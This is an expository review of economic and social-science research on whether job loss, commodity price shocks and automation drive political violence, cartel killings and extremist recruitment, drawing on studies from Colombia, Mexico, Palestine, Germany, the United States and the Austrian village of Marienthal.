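Wages in a Colombian coffee village depend on the price of coffee in New York. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) uses data on about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during Colombia's long civil war. It compares places that grew a lot of coffee, or produced oil, with places that did not, before and after prices moved.

Dube and Vargas found that when the coffee price collapsed in the late 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in coffee municipalities than elsewhere. They estimate that the 68 per cent fall in the price between 1997 and 2003 led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 8 per cent more clashes in the average coffee municipality. In the oil region, by contrast, a higher oil price brought more money into local government budgets and more violence. They found the same difference between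 farm products and natural resources across six other commodities.

The threshold model explains the split once it includes what the armed group pays. Suppose a militia in the invented region captures a pipeline and can raise its pay by $2 a day. Someone who used to need $8 to stay in lawful work now needs $10. With wages still at $10, the number of recruits doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, just as it did when wages fell by $2. Lower wages and richer loot have the same effect on recruitment, and a rise in a commodity's price can increase both wages and loot. When the price of coffee rises, growers hire more pickers, and wages rise by more than the militia can add to its pay by skimming from the harvest, so recruits leave. When the price of oil rises, hardly any new jobs appear, but there is more to steal or extort, so the militia gains recruits.

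In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) checked whether this holds beyond Colombia. They began with more than 3,300 records, kept 46 natural experiments in which world prices had moved for reasons unrelated to local conflict, and could put 37 of them on a common scale. Prices had no effect on conflict when all commodities were pooled. The table separates the commodities by type. Each figure is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. The last column allows the true effect to differ from place to place.

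| Commodity | Employs many people | Easy to loot | Average effect | Effect if places differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | Yes | No | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Small-scale minerals, such as river diamonds | Yes | Yes | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Oil and gas | No | Partly, through pipelines | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Industrial mining | No | No | 0.000 | +0.003 |

These numbers look tiny, partly because attacks are rare and their standard deviation is large compared with their average. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190 per cent rise in the coffee price between 1993 and 1998 would have cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. Dube and Vargas found an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. The 68 per cent price fall they studied would roughly undo a 190 per cent rise, so by Blair and colleagues' estimate attacks should have more than doubled, but Dube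 and Vargas found increases of 4 to 8 per cent. Part of the gap may be because the average coffee municipality in Dube and Vargas's study grew only a little coffee.

The result for farm products is also less secure than the first column suggests. If the effect is allowed to vary between places, its average is −0.009, which could easily be chance. The estimated spread between places is about 0.033, so, taken literally, higher farm prices would make conflict worse in roughly four settings out of ten. Some of these exceptions support the theory. Crost and Felter, whom Blair and colleagues cite, found that higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms grew it by hand. Less of the money goes to workers on a plantation. By the same logic, a landowner who replaces pickers with machines makes a coffee district more like an oil field, with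 a valuable product to fight over and few wages to keep people from fighting.

None of this settled whether lost farm income causes full civil wars, which the standard definition sets at 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman had found little sign that it does. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalysed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and traced their result to the way they built their price index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by the country's recent exports and updated the weights every year. If farmers abandon coffee because they expect a war, the index changes even if the world price does not. Ciccone held the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices cut the risk that a civil war would start by about 30 per cent. If a country's yearly risk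 were 2 per cent, such a rise would cut it to 1.4 per cent and, since the model is linear, an equal fall in prices would raise it to 2.6 per cent.

A price index with fixed weights is the better choice for this question. But a fall in export prices also reduces government revenue, so a national index reflects more than changes in wages. The Colombian study is better evidence for the wage explanation because it measured wages and found that they fell.

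### Factory jobs in Mexico

Coffee pickers differ greatly from the workers whom automation is likely to displace. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, by Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018), is the closest study to that case. It covers factory workers in about 520 urban municipalities. Their employers lost sales in the United States to Chinese competitors. Competition from cheaper foreign factories, like automation, eliminates jobs without a dispute between workers and the state.

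Towns that lost jobs might have been turning violent anyway. To avoid this problem, Dell and colleagues used each town's initial industries and the overall growth of Chinese exports to predict the competition it would face, and used that prediction as their instrument. Towns that made clothes faced competition earlier than towns that made computers. The researchers also found that towns that lost jobs after 2007 had not been on a different path over the previous 15 years.

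In Mexico between 2007 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation loss of factory jobs, equal to about 5 per cent of a town's non-farm workforce, raised drug-related killings by 5.4 per 100,000 people a year. In a city of 500,000, that is 27 more deaths a year. Drug killings rose by 15 per 100,000 on average in these years, so job loss accounts for a modest part of the violence, and the estimate only narrowly passes a lenient test of significance. The estimate was more than twice as large, about 12, for job losses likely to fall on young men with little schooling. The link also appears from 1998 to 2003, when murder was declining, which makes it less likely to be a by-product of the drug war.

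Whether lost jobs led to more killings depended on whether a criminal organisation was already present. In the quarter or so of municipalities with no drug trade at the start, lost jobs had no effect on killings. Where a major cartel was already operating, the same loss raised drug killings by about 30 per 100,000, though that estimate is imprecise. Dell and colleagues think this is because cartels depend on local workers. Their largest group of employees is lookouts, who watch for police and rivals and have to know the neighbourhood. When local factories close, lookouts become cheaper, the town becomes a more profitable route for cocaine, and cartels fight for control of it. Consistent with this, cocaine seizures rose where jobs disappeared, most of all in cartel towns, while seizures of other drugs did not.

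Smuggling profits can drive violence in Mexico without any change in wages. *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of the 1994 trade agreement. The study found that drug-related killings rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people, or 26 per cent, in municipalities on likely smuggling routes compared with those off them, and that changes in what workers could earn did not explain the rise.

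Both Mexican studies count killings by criminals, and most of the victims in Dell and colleagues' data were traffickers killed by other traffickers. These killings are not political violence, because the killers had no political aim. The studies show that displaced factory workers can make an armed organisation stronger, and layoffs and lost tariff protection have also raised ordinary crime in Brazil. Whether a rebel movement would also gain from displaced workers depends on whether it hires people the way a cartel does.

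### Who joins when jobs disappear

Some groups turn volunteers away. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, one of the main problems for Hamas, the Islamist movement, was choosing among the many people who offered to carry out suicide attacks. Higher unemployment would then give its commanders better attackers to choose from without necessarily producing more attacks. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita had predicted this, arguing that only the least able people volunteer in good times because able people have good jobs, but that in a slump able people become available too.

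Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor tested this in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, using data on all 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks on Israeli targets from 2000 to 2006. They measured joblessness in each attacker's home district in the quarter before the attack, counting people who had stopped looking for work as jobless. When joblessness was one percentage point higher, the next attacker was 1.4 points more likely to have some university education and 0.8 points more likely to have been involved in terrorism before. A typical rise of 5 points would increase the chance that an attacker had some university education from about 20 per cent to about 26. Attackers from districts with more joblessness also tended to strike larger cities.

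The number of attacks, however, was no longer linked to joblessness once Benmelech and colleagues controlled for differences between years. As joblessness rose, Hamas accounted for a larger share of the attackers, and its rivals Fatah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for a smaller one. Hamas ran schools and clinics and paid welfare, which are worth more to a family that has lost its income, so it could ask more of its members in return.

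The researchers had too few attackers to compare each district with itself over time when they studied the attackers' quality. Jenin and Nablus, which produced 45 per cent of the attackers, may have differed from other districts in ways unrelated to jobs. The pattern is still plausible, and it implies that if automation displaces office workers and graduates, the number of attacks could stay flat while the attackers become more capable.

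Brockmeyer, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment*, used leaked personnel files on 3,965 foreigners who had joined Islamic State and found that unemployment in a country was associated with the number of recruits it sent. The relationship changed with distance, most plausibly because a jobless man far from Syria could not afford the journey. Islamic State held territory and presumably had a use for nearly everyone who came, whereas Hamas needed only a few people for each operation. Unemployment would then raise the number of recruits to Islamic State and the quality of recruits to Hamas. The Islamic State result is an association between countries, though, and has the same weaknesses as other such comparisons.

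### When the mechanism works

The model predicts violence best where an armed organisation pays its recruits. In Mexico, lost jobs led to killings only where there was already a drug trade to employ people. A man who loses his job at a car plant in a country without militias has no armed group to hire him, however low a wage he would accept. The reward can also be something other than a wage, such as land. Berman and colleagues cite research on rural Brazil, where poor people invaded large estates after economic shocks, more often where land ownership was very unequal.

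Weak policing makes recruiting easier because people who join an armed group are less likely to go to prison. Dell and colleagues report that at the height of Mexico's drug war the authorities solved only about a fifth of murders, and as few as 4 per cent in the worst states. They contrast this with countries with strong institutions, where most research finds that job prospects have little effect on violent crime. But even where policing is good, the threat of a criminal record deters someone who never expects to work again less than it deters someone with a career. This is the only way lost wages could encourage a lone attacker, whom nobody pays.

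The loss of income also has to last. Joining an armed group usually closes off lawful work for years, so the relevant wage is what a person expects to earn over those years. Suppose a man who earned $10 a day is laid off for three months and then returns to the same pay. Over five years he averages $9.50 a day, so if he would join only below $8, he stays out. If the job is gone for good and he can find only casual work at $4, he joins. This is a prediction of the model, and none of these studies directly compares short and long spells without work, but the evidence fits it. The Colombian coffee price stayed low for years, and the Mexican factories lost sales to competitors that stayed in the market.

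## How job loss becomes a grievance against someone

Hiring by cartels and militias can explain some violence by jobless men, but lone gunmen and most rioters are not paid. Other researchers look at anger instead of wages. They mainly argue that losing a job pushes people towards violence only if they see the loss as a wrong that someone did to them.

### Expectations and standing

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr traced rebellion to relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they have. Suppose a cleaner feels entitled to $28,000 a year and earns $26,000, while a translator feels entitled to $80,000 but earns $45,000 after software takes over most of her work. The translator still earns much more, but her gap is $35,000 and the cleaner's is $2,000. Gurr thought the gap leads to violence only if many people feel it strongly,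 blame political leaders for it, and then judge that force is justified and that the state is weak enough for them to resist.

James Davies, another political scientist, had argued in 1962 that revolutions tend to follow a long rise in living standards that suddenly reverses. People keep expecting more after their incomes fall, so a gap quickly opens between what they expect and what they have. He based this on the Russian revolution of 1917, the Egyptian revolution of 1952 and Dorr's Rebellion, an uprising in Rhode Island in 1842. Because he chose cases in which people did revolt, we can't learn from them how often a reversal leads to no revolt. The United States after 1929 fits his pattern closely. Output grew through most of the 1920s, then fell by more than a quarter in four years, and about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed by 1933. Americans marched and sometimes rioted, but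 there was no revolution.

Later researchers paid more attention to groups. Researchers modelling civil wars in the early 2000s had found that inequality between individuals did not predict war, which many people took as evidence against Gurr's theory. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch replied in 2011 that these models had measured the wrong inequality, because rebels compare their own group with others. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output to work out how rich each group was relative to its country. Groups much poorer or much richer than the average were more likely to fight the state. On this view, automation that eliminated 5 per cent of the jobs in every region would be less dangerous than automation that eliminated a third of one ethnic minority's jobs, even if the national total were the same.

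In 2017, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall applied the idea of status to rich democracies, using surveys that asked people to place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. People who put themselves lower were more likely to vote for the populist right, and men without a degree had fallen relative to others since the late 1980s. The study shows that lost standing has political effects, but not whether they include violence, since many angry people may vote instead of rioting.

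### Blame and redress

Suppose an insurer dismisses 300 claims clerks and replaces them with software. A clerk is more likely to blame someone for the loss if the chief executive promised last year that there would be no layoffs, or if the company took a public subsidy to keep the office open. Even then, a tribunal might award her compensation, her union might win severance pay, and she can vote against the minister who granted the subsidy. Theories of grievance predict violence mainly where people blame someone and such remedies are missing or have failed. Blame may be harder to assign when software replaces workers, though people who want someone to blame often find someone.

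In *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)*, Jensen and LaFree (2016) wrote life histories of 56 Americans who had become extremists and scored each life on a list of conditions. Two conditions were present whenever violence was: a sense that the person's community was a victim, and a radical change in how the person interpreted the world. Most of the routes to violence that they identified also included a loss of significance, personal trauma or a crisis in the community.

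This is partly true by definition, so it supports the idea that blame is necessary less strongly than it seems to. Most extremist ideologies are stories about a wronged community, so anyone who adopts one will have a sense of victimhood, whether or not it came before the ideology. Jensen and LaFree's routes also did not account for 15 of the 35 violent cases they analysed.

### Violent opinions and violent acts

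Most people who approve of political violence never commit any. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, put the share who do at less than 1 per cent. They pooled 127 studies from democracies and separated three outcomes: opinions that justify violence, willingness to join in it, and violent acts. The table gives their average correlations, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they move together perfectly. The review calls correlations below 0.10 very small and those between 0.30 and 0.50 moderate.

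| Factor | Opinions | Willingness | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | 0.05 | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.19 |
| Recent loss of a job | No estimate | No estimate | 0.37 |
| Feeling personally worse off than others | 0.11 | 0.14 (could be chance) | No estimate |
| Feeling that one's group is worse off | 0.16 | 0.36 | No estimate |
| Feeling unjustly treated | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Seeing a powerful group as a threat to one's own | 0.35 | 0.26 | No estimate |

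Unemployment is barely related to whether people justify political violence. If 10 per cent of adults were unemployed and 10 per cent justified it, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that 14.5 per cent of the unemployed justified it, against 9.5 per cent of everyone else. That gap would amount to about 50,000 extra sympathisers among a million unemployed people. Even if unemployment caused the whole gap, fewer than 500 of them would ever act, and probably far fewer.

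Willingness to use violence is more closely linked to beliefs about one's group than to being unemployed. Feeling that one's group is worse off accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in that willingness, while being unemployed accounts for less than half of 1 per cent. Studies of young people show a similar pattern. *Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People* (Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann, 2022) combined 95 samples from 23 countries and found correlations of 0.19 for group deprivation and about 0.30 for believing that another group threatens one's own, but no detectable effect of low self-esteem. *Risk factors for (violent) radicalization in juveniles*, by Emmelkamp, Asscher and colleagues, found a medium-sized effect for believing that one's group is superior and a small one for having little education.

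These comparisons overstate the influence of beliefs about deprivation. In most of the surveys, the same person answered questions about deprivation and violence in one sitting, and someone who already justifies violence has a reason to report that his group is badly treated. Nine in ten of the samples in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review were surveyed at a single point in time. Jahnke and colleagues found seven studies that followed young people over time and one that tested an intervention, and these mostly agreed with the surveys. People are less likely to misreport being unemployed to fit their politics.

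The evidence that blocked remedies matter is weaker. *Protective factors against extremism and violent radicalization in youth* (Duindam, van Loon and Lösel, 2025) found that young people who thought the authorities treated people fairly were slightly less prone to extremism, with a correlation of −0.11. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, the same factor had a correlation of −0.08 with violent opinions, which could be due to chance. Trust in institutions had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.17), and so did respect for the law's legitimacy when the outcome was violent acts. All of these correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but they measure faith in courts and police in general. A laid-off worker who trusts the courts may still have no legal claim against her employer.

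The ranking is different for violent acts. Unemployment has a correlation of 0.19 with them, almost four times its correlation with opinions. If a study compared equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, and a fifth of all of them were unemployed, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 28 per cent of the attackers and about 12 per cent of the non-attackers were unemployed. Recent job loss has an even larger correlation with violent acts, but that figure comes from only two studies.

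The studies behind the 0.19 average also disagree sharply. The correlation between unemployment and violent acts was 0.29 in Europe but only 0.06 in the United States, where it could be due to chance. Each figure comes from two studies. Wolfowicz and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some of it may arise because a few studies compared terrorists with the general public and others compared them with extremists who had not used violence.

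### The working lives of known attackers

In the United States, a poor work record seems only weakly related to who becomes an extremist, but it is more closely related to which extremists turn violent. *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (LaFree, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) compared violent and non-violent extremists in a database of 1,473 people who had become extremists in the country. Those without stable employment were more likely to be violent, even after the researchers allowed for mental illness, criminal records and radical friends. Education and marriage made no significant difference. Using the same database, Jensen and LaFree found that economic deprivation was no more common among extremists than in the general population.

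Criminologists explain this with the idea of social control. A steady job fills the day, surrounds a person with people who would disapprove of violence, and gives him something to lose. The same pattern could arise if whatever made someone lose his jobs also made him violent. START's *Comparing Violent and Non-Violent Offenders* (2023), which uses a later version of the database, found that mental illness, drug abuse and earlier crime tend to occur together, and that people with poor work histories are more likely to commit extremist violence. LaFree and colleagues' statistical controls reduce this worry but can't remove it, because the data come from newspapers, court records and similar sources, which seldom cover a person's whole working life.

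A more basic problem is that most people who lost their jobs to automation would not have an unstable work history. A bookkeeper dismissed after 25 years with one firm has a very stable history, so she would count as low risk by this measure. The database also counts a crime as violent only if the offender meant to hurt or kill someone. A group that cleared the people out of a warehouse and then burned it down to destroy the robots would be recorded as non-violent, although arson for a political end is political violence. Job loss might well lead to more sabotage like this, which a study based on these data would wrongly count as non-violent.

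Comparisons with the general public have mostly found terrorists no worse off. In 2003 Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková examined 129 fighters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, who had died in action. Of these, 28 per cent came from poor families, against 33 per cent of the comparable Lebanese population, and 47 per cent had at least secondary schooling, against 38 per cent. They also found in Palestinian opinion polls that the unemployed were no more likely than others to support attacks on Israelis. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite research by Claude Berrebi in which 90 per cent of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, against 60 per cent of the general population. *Toward a Behavioral Model of Homegrown Radicalization Trajectories* (2016) describes extremists inspired by al-Qaeda as often well educated and rarely having the social and economic problems common among ordinary violent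 criminals.

The best objection to these comparisons is that a group with more volunteers than it needs, as Hamas had, can pick the most able. Its attackers may then look prosperous even if most of the volunteers came forward because they were jobless. The objection is weaker for the opinion polls, because nobody selected the respondents for their skills, and it doesn't apply to people who act alone.

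No one screened the crowd that attacked the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. Robert Pape and Keven Ruby of the University of Chicago studied 193 people arrested in the first weeks after the attack. Only about 9 per cent were unemployed, when the national rate was between 6 and 7 per cent, and in so small a group the difference could easily be chance. About 40 per cent owned businesses or held white-collar jobs. Among right-wing extremists arrested in the preceding years, about a quarter had been unemployed. These figures are hard to reconcile with any theory that violence comes mainly from people without work.

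Rioters who had jobs were not necessarily financially secure. The *Washington Post* searched public records for 125 defendants and found that nearly 60 per cent had had money troubles over the previous two decades, such as bankruptcies, unpaid taxes or threatened evictions. Their bankruptcy rate was almost twice that of the American public. Pape and his colleagues also found that defendants came disproportionately from counties where the white share of the population had fallen fastest, which they took as a sign of fear about losing status. That inference is less certain than the employment figures, because county population data cannot show why a particular resident travelled to Washington, and counties where the white share is falling also tend to be large and close to cities. The crowd had come to overturn an election that many of them wrongly believed Donald Trump had won.

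### Who bears the anger

People who lose work to a machine may turn on someone other than its owner. The main evidence comes from Germany, where both unemployment and right-wing crime were much higher in the former communist East than in the West after reunification. In *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime*, Zweimüller, Falk and Kuhn compared unemployment and right-wing crime across the German states in the late 1990s and found more right-wing crime when unemployment was high. Differences in unemployment accounted for most of the gap in right-wing crime between East and West. Many Germans had attributed the gap to upbringing under communism, which would have meant that economic policy could do little to reduce it.

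In 1997, Krueger and another economist, Jörn-Steffen Pischke, had found nearly the opposite. They compared German counties in the early 1990s and found that unemployment made no difference to the number of attacks on foreigners once they allowed for whether a county was in the East. In both studies, the places with high unemployment were mostly in the East, so it is hard to separate the effect of joblessness from the effects of other differences between East and West. Zweimüller and colleagues could separate them better because they also observed what happened as unemployment changed within a state.

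But their result is less alarming than it first appears, because the link was much stronger for non-violent offences than for violent ones, and in Germany the non-violent offences include displaying a swastika or shouting a Nazi slogan. These offences are closer to the opinions than to the acts in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review. State totals also can't show whether the offenders were unemployed.

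American evidence on scapegoating is mixed too. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that white mobs in the South had lynched more Black people in years when the price of cotton was low. In 1998 Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich extended the data through the Depression and found that the relationship disappeared. They also found that hate crimes in New York City did not rise and fall with unemployment. They suspected that frustration alone has little effect unless political leaders or organised groups direct it at someone.

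The stories people hear when they lose their jobs may matter as much as the job losses. According to the Social Science Research Council, the gunmen who attacked mosques in Christchurch, a synagogue in Pittsburgh, a Walmart in El Paso and a supermarket in Buffalo all cited the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white people with immigrants. The theory gives people who fear losing their place in society someone to blame and someone nearby to attack. Millions of people have come across it and only a handful have killed for it, so it explains whom these men attacked better than why they attacked at all.

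START's figures give a rough idea of how often American extremists blame minorities and how often they blame business. Of the violent offenders in its database, 54.1 per cent belonged to the far right, and 67.4 per cent of those had ties to white supremacist or nativist movements, or about 36 per cent of all violent offenders. The far left made up 11.3 per cent, and 48.8 per cent of those were anti-capitalists or anarchists, or under 6 per cent of all violent offenders. The ratio of more than six to one exaggerates the difference, since these data usually count sabotage of company property as non-violent. Perhaps few of these people had lost a job. But if mass layoffs strengthened existing American extremist movements in proportion to their present size, immigrants and minorities would be in more danger than executives.

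Employers can also become targets. After the insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in 2024, people across the political spectrum praised the gunman online before anyone knew his identity or motive. Their anger was about health insurance, but it shows how quickly the public can blame a company when its decisions have directly hurt many people.

### Whether lost standing matters more than lost work

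People who think their group is losing ground, or that another group threatens it, are fairly clearly more inclined to justify or consider violence than people who are merely unemployed, and the gap is too large for survey artefacts to explain all of it. These factors can't be ranked this way for violent acts. The closest comparison in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review is between unemployment, with an estimate of 0.19, and a feeling of personal injustice, with 0.15, but the plausible range for unemployment, 0.06 to 0.31, includes both figures. The review has no estimate for group deprivation and violent acts, because researchers can find out whether a dead attacker had a job much more easily than whether he felt looked down on.

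The Capitol defendants are the best reason to think that social standing matters for acts as well, since most of them had jobs. That evidence is limited because nobody measured how much standing they thought they had lost.

Treating joblessness and lost standing as competing explanations can also mislead, because losing a job is one way of losing standing. Take an invented sample of 1,000 displaced workers and 1,000 who kept their jobs. Suppose 40 per cent of the displaced workers feel they have lost their place in society, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Suppose also that, with or without a job, 5 per cent of people who feel this way would join a violent protest, compared with 1 per cent of people who don't. Then 26 of the displaced workers would join, compared with 14 of the others. In a regression that included both factors, lost standing would account for the whole difference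 and displacement for none of it, even though displacement had nearly doubled the number of people willing to join. A government that took this result literally might wrongly conclude that layoffs do not raise the risk of violence.

People can also lose standing before they lose a job. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite the criminologist Robert Agnew, who argues that hardship people merely expect may push them towards extremism, and they note that some people take up the cause of a deprived group they don't belong to. If Agnew is right, the people most open to violence would include accountants who still have jobs but expect software to replace them. Unemployment figures would not include these accountants, so a researcher who waited for joblessness to rise before studying its effects would start too late.

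## Why many of the unemployed withdraw from politics

Losing a job often makes people passive. After a year out of work, someone may have drifted away from her colleagues and her union and no longer believe that anything she does will help. If most people respond like this, mass joblessness could leave a country with fewer activists of every kind, including violent ones.

### A village without work

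The Austrian village of Marienthal grew up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. *The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) gives its population as 1,486. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes the village more than two years after the closure, when only one family in five still had a member in regular work and three-quarters lived on unemployment payments.

The researchers, most of them young psychologists from Vienna, worked there between December 1931 and May 1932. To win people's trust they handed out clothes, taught dressmaking and brought in doctors. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also hid behind a window with a watch and timed people walking down the main street.

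The unemployed men had lost their sense of time. One man could account for the hours before lunch only by writing "in the meantime midday comes around". Of 33 men timed on the street, 18 walked at two miles an hour. The women still had households to run, and 10 of the 17 who were timed walked at three miles an hour.

The village had been known for its political life. The table shows how reading and membership changed.

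| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics | 1927–30 | −27% |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Membership of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
| Membership of the cycling club, which helped with insurance | 1927–31 | No change |
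| Membership of the cremation society, which covered funeral costs | 1927–31 | +19% |

Lack of money explains little of this withdrawal. The library had dropped its borrowing fee, the Social Democratic newspaper's special rate for the unemployed made it cheaper than the lighter paper, and the clubs charged jobless members almost nothing. Only seven of the local Young Socialists' 37 members were unemployed. However, most of the comparisons begin two years before the factory closed, so some of the decline may predate the closure.

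After the factory in Marienthal closed, turnout stayed between 92 and 94 per cent, but voting was compulsory. The parties' shares of the vote also hardly changed. Party meetings had often ended in fist fights before the closure, but in the 1932 campaign, which was heated elsewhere in Austria, the only incident in Marienthal was a few destroyed posters. People turned on their neighbours instead. Anonymous letters accusing others of working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 were unfounded.

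Jahoda and colleagues classed 70 per cent of families as resigned, meaning that they kept their homes and children in order but had no plans or hopes. They classed 23 per cent as unbroken and 7 per cent as broken by despair or apathy. The 7 per cent is close to a count, but the other two figures are extrapolations. The researchers studied 100 families in detail, chosen because they were the neediest, and assumed that the rest of the village divided between resigned and unbroken in the same proportion. The better-off families were probably less resigned, so the 70 per cent is probably too high. About 60 people, most of them under 40, had also emigrated since 1930, so the village may have seemed passive partly because its most energetic people had left.

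The finding is more believable because it went against the researchers' own politics. They were close to Austria's Social Democrats, and Marxists of the time expected the collapse of capitalism to bring revolution. Clavey argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* (2019) that later admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. Radical opinions did survive in Marienthal. The researchers held a competition for young people to write about their future, but only 15 entered, although the prize was a new pair of trousers. The apprentices described careers, while the unemployed wrote about socialism and world revolution but had no plans of their own.

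### Voting and political interest since the 1970s

Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba, who surveyed American workers in the 1970s for their book *Injury to Insult*, found that unemployment caused hardship but did little to change people's wider political views or unite them behind a cause. The unemployed were less active in politics than people with jobs, largely because they had less education and income to begin with. In earlier work using a 1939 survey, Schlozman and Verba linked the lack of radical politics in the American Depression to people's lasting optimism about the future and belief in individual effort.

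A survey taken at one moment cannot easily separate the effect of losing a job from differences between people that existed before. Panel studies do this better because they follow the same people for years. Munoz and Galais's *Unemployment and Political Apathy*, a panel study of Spain from 2010 to 2012, found that people became less interested in politics and took part less after some time without work. At the time, more than a fifth of the Spanish labour force was unemployed and there were large protests against austerity.

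*Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) used British panel data from 1991 to 2020 and estimated that unemployment lowered turnout by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, or about 2.3 percentage points if 70 per cent of people normally vote. Swedish voting registers from 1970 to 2018 also show a modest drop. In Norway, however, the master's thesis *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024) found that people were more likely to vote if they were unemployed at the time of an election.

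Young people seem to withdraw most. The effect of unemployment was stronger among them in both Britain and Sweden. *Off to a Bad Start*, which uses German panel data, links unemployment in early adulthood to a lasting loss of political interest but finds no effect later in life. People tend to form political habits early, partly at work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software at 50 may therefore keep voting and attending meetings, while a graduate who never finds a first job may not start.

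These effects are much smaller than the collapse in Marienthal, where relief payments were tiny and almost everyone had lost work at once. They are also averages, which can hide a violent minority. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, 2,300 of them stop voting, and the number in militant groups rises from 10 to 20. Researchers using an ordinary survey would find a withdrawal from politics and miss the ten new militants.

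### Protest and violence in the Middle East and North Africa

After the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011, many commentators blamed unemployed young people. Paasonen tested this with several surveys and found that the unemployed were no more likely than the employed to have taken part. Paasonen's wider analysis of surveys from the region, *Does Unemployment Drive Political Violence and Protest?* (2022), found that the unemployed were also no more likely to accept political violence or to demonstrate.

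Paasonen later used a more detailed 2015–2016 survey of 10,000 people aged 15 to 29 in five countries. People who were neither clearly employed nor clearly unemployed were substantially more likely than the employed to take part in demonstrations and political violence. So were workers who disliked their jobs or worked few hours, and people with more assets. Tampere University, where Paasonen did the research, stresses that few people in any group took part.

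The Tunisian uprising began after Mohamed Bouazizi, a street fruit seller and so officially employed, set himself on fire when officials confiscated his goods. His case supports Cramer's doubt that the line between employed and unemployed is the right one to study.

The surveys can miss political violence because respondents may hide it and interviewers rarely reach people in armed groups or prisons. Comparisons of individuals also miss indirect links, since a teacher who marches because her sons have no work counts as an employed protester. The results are good evidence that the jobless are not the main participants, but weaker evidence that joblessness does not matter.

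### Losing work and fearing its loss

Germany in the early 1930s is the usual example of mass unemployment destroying a democracy. Support for the Nazis rose from under 3 per cent of eligible voters in December 1924 to 31.1 per cent in July 1932, while the economy shrank by more than a quarter. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, studied which groups shifted towards the Nazis more than the country as a whole did.

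Because the ballot was secret and reliable surveys did not exist, King and colleagues had to infer individual votes from election results and census data for 681 districts. If a district had 635 Nazi voters and 247 domestic workers, for example, anywhere from none to all of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. The researchers combined limits like these with a statistical model of how votes varied between districts. This method leaves a lot of uncertainty because they had to estimate 30 unknown numbers for each area from 11 known totals, and they do not call their answer definitive.

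The unemployed and workers at high risk of unemployment turned disproportionately to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, to a lesser extent to the Social Democrats. The government was dismantling unemployment insurance, and the Communists aimed their policies directly at people without work. Support for the Nazis was most disproportionate among people the slump had impoverished but who were unlikely to become unemployed, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, domestic workers and people who worked for relatives. In Catholic areas, many domestic workers stayed with the Catholic Centre Party.

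The German results do not quite fit the idea that losing a job makes people passive while fearing its loss makes them extreme. The workers with most reason to fear unemployment voted much like those who were already unemployed. The Nazis gained most from people who feared for their income and independence. Better evidence about fear comes from the United States, where Anthony Mughan and Dean Lacy found that worry about job security was a major reason for voting for Ross Perot, the Reform Party's candidate for president in 1996.

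A worker who fears for her job still has an income, colleagues and something to defend, so she is plausibly easier to mobilise than someone who lost her job two years ago. There are also more workers like her, since software that replaces one clerk in ten can frighten the other nine. But Mughan and Lacy studied votes, and neither their results nor the German ones show that frightened workers are more likely to use force.

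### Deaths from drugs and suicide

Some of the harm that follows job loss is self-inflicted. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott compared American counties before and after 2000, when Congress permanently removed the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Counties whose industries were more exposed to Chinese competition later had higher rates of suicide and related deaths, especially among white men.

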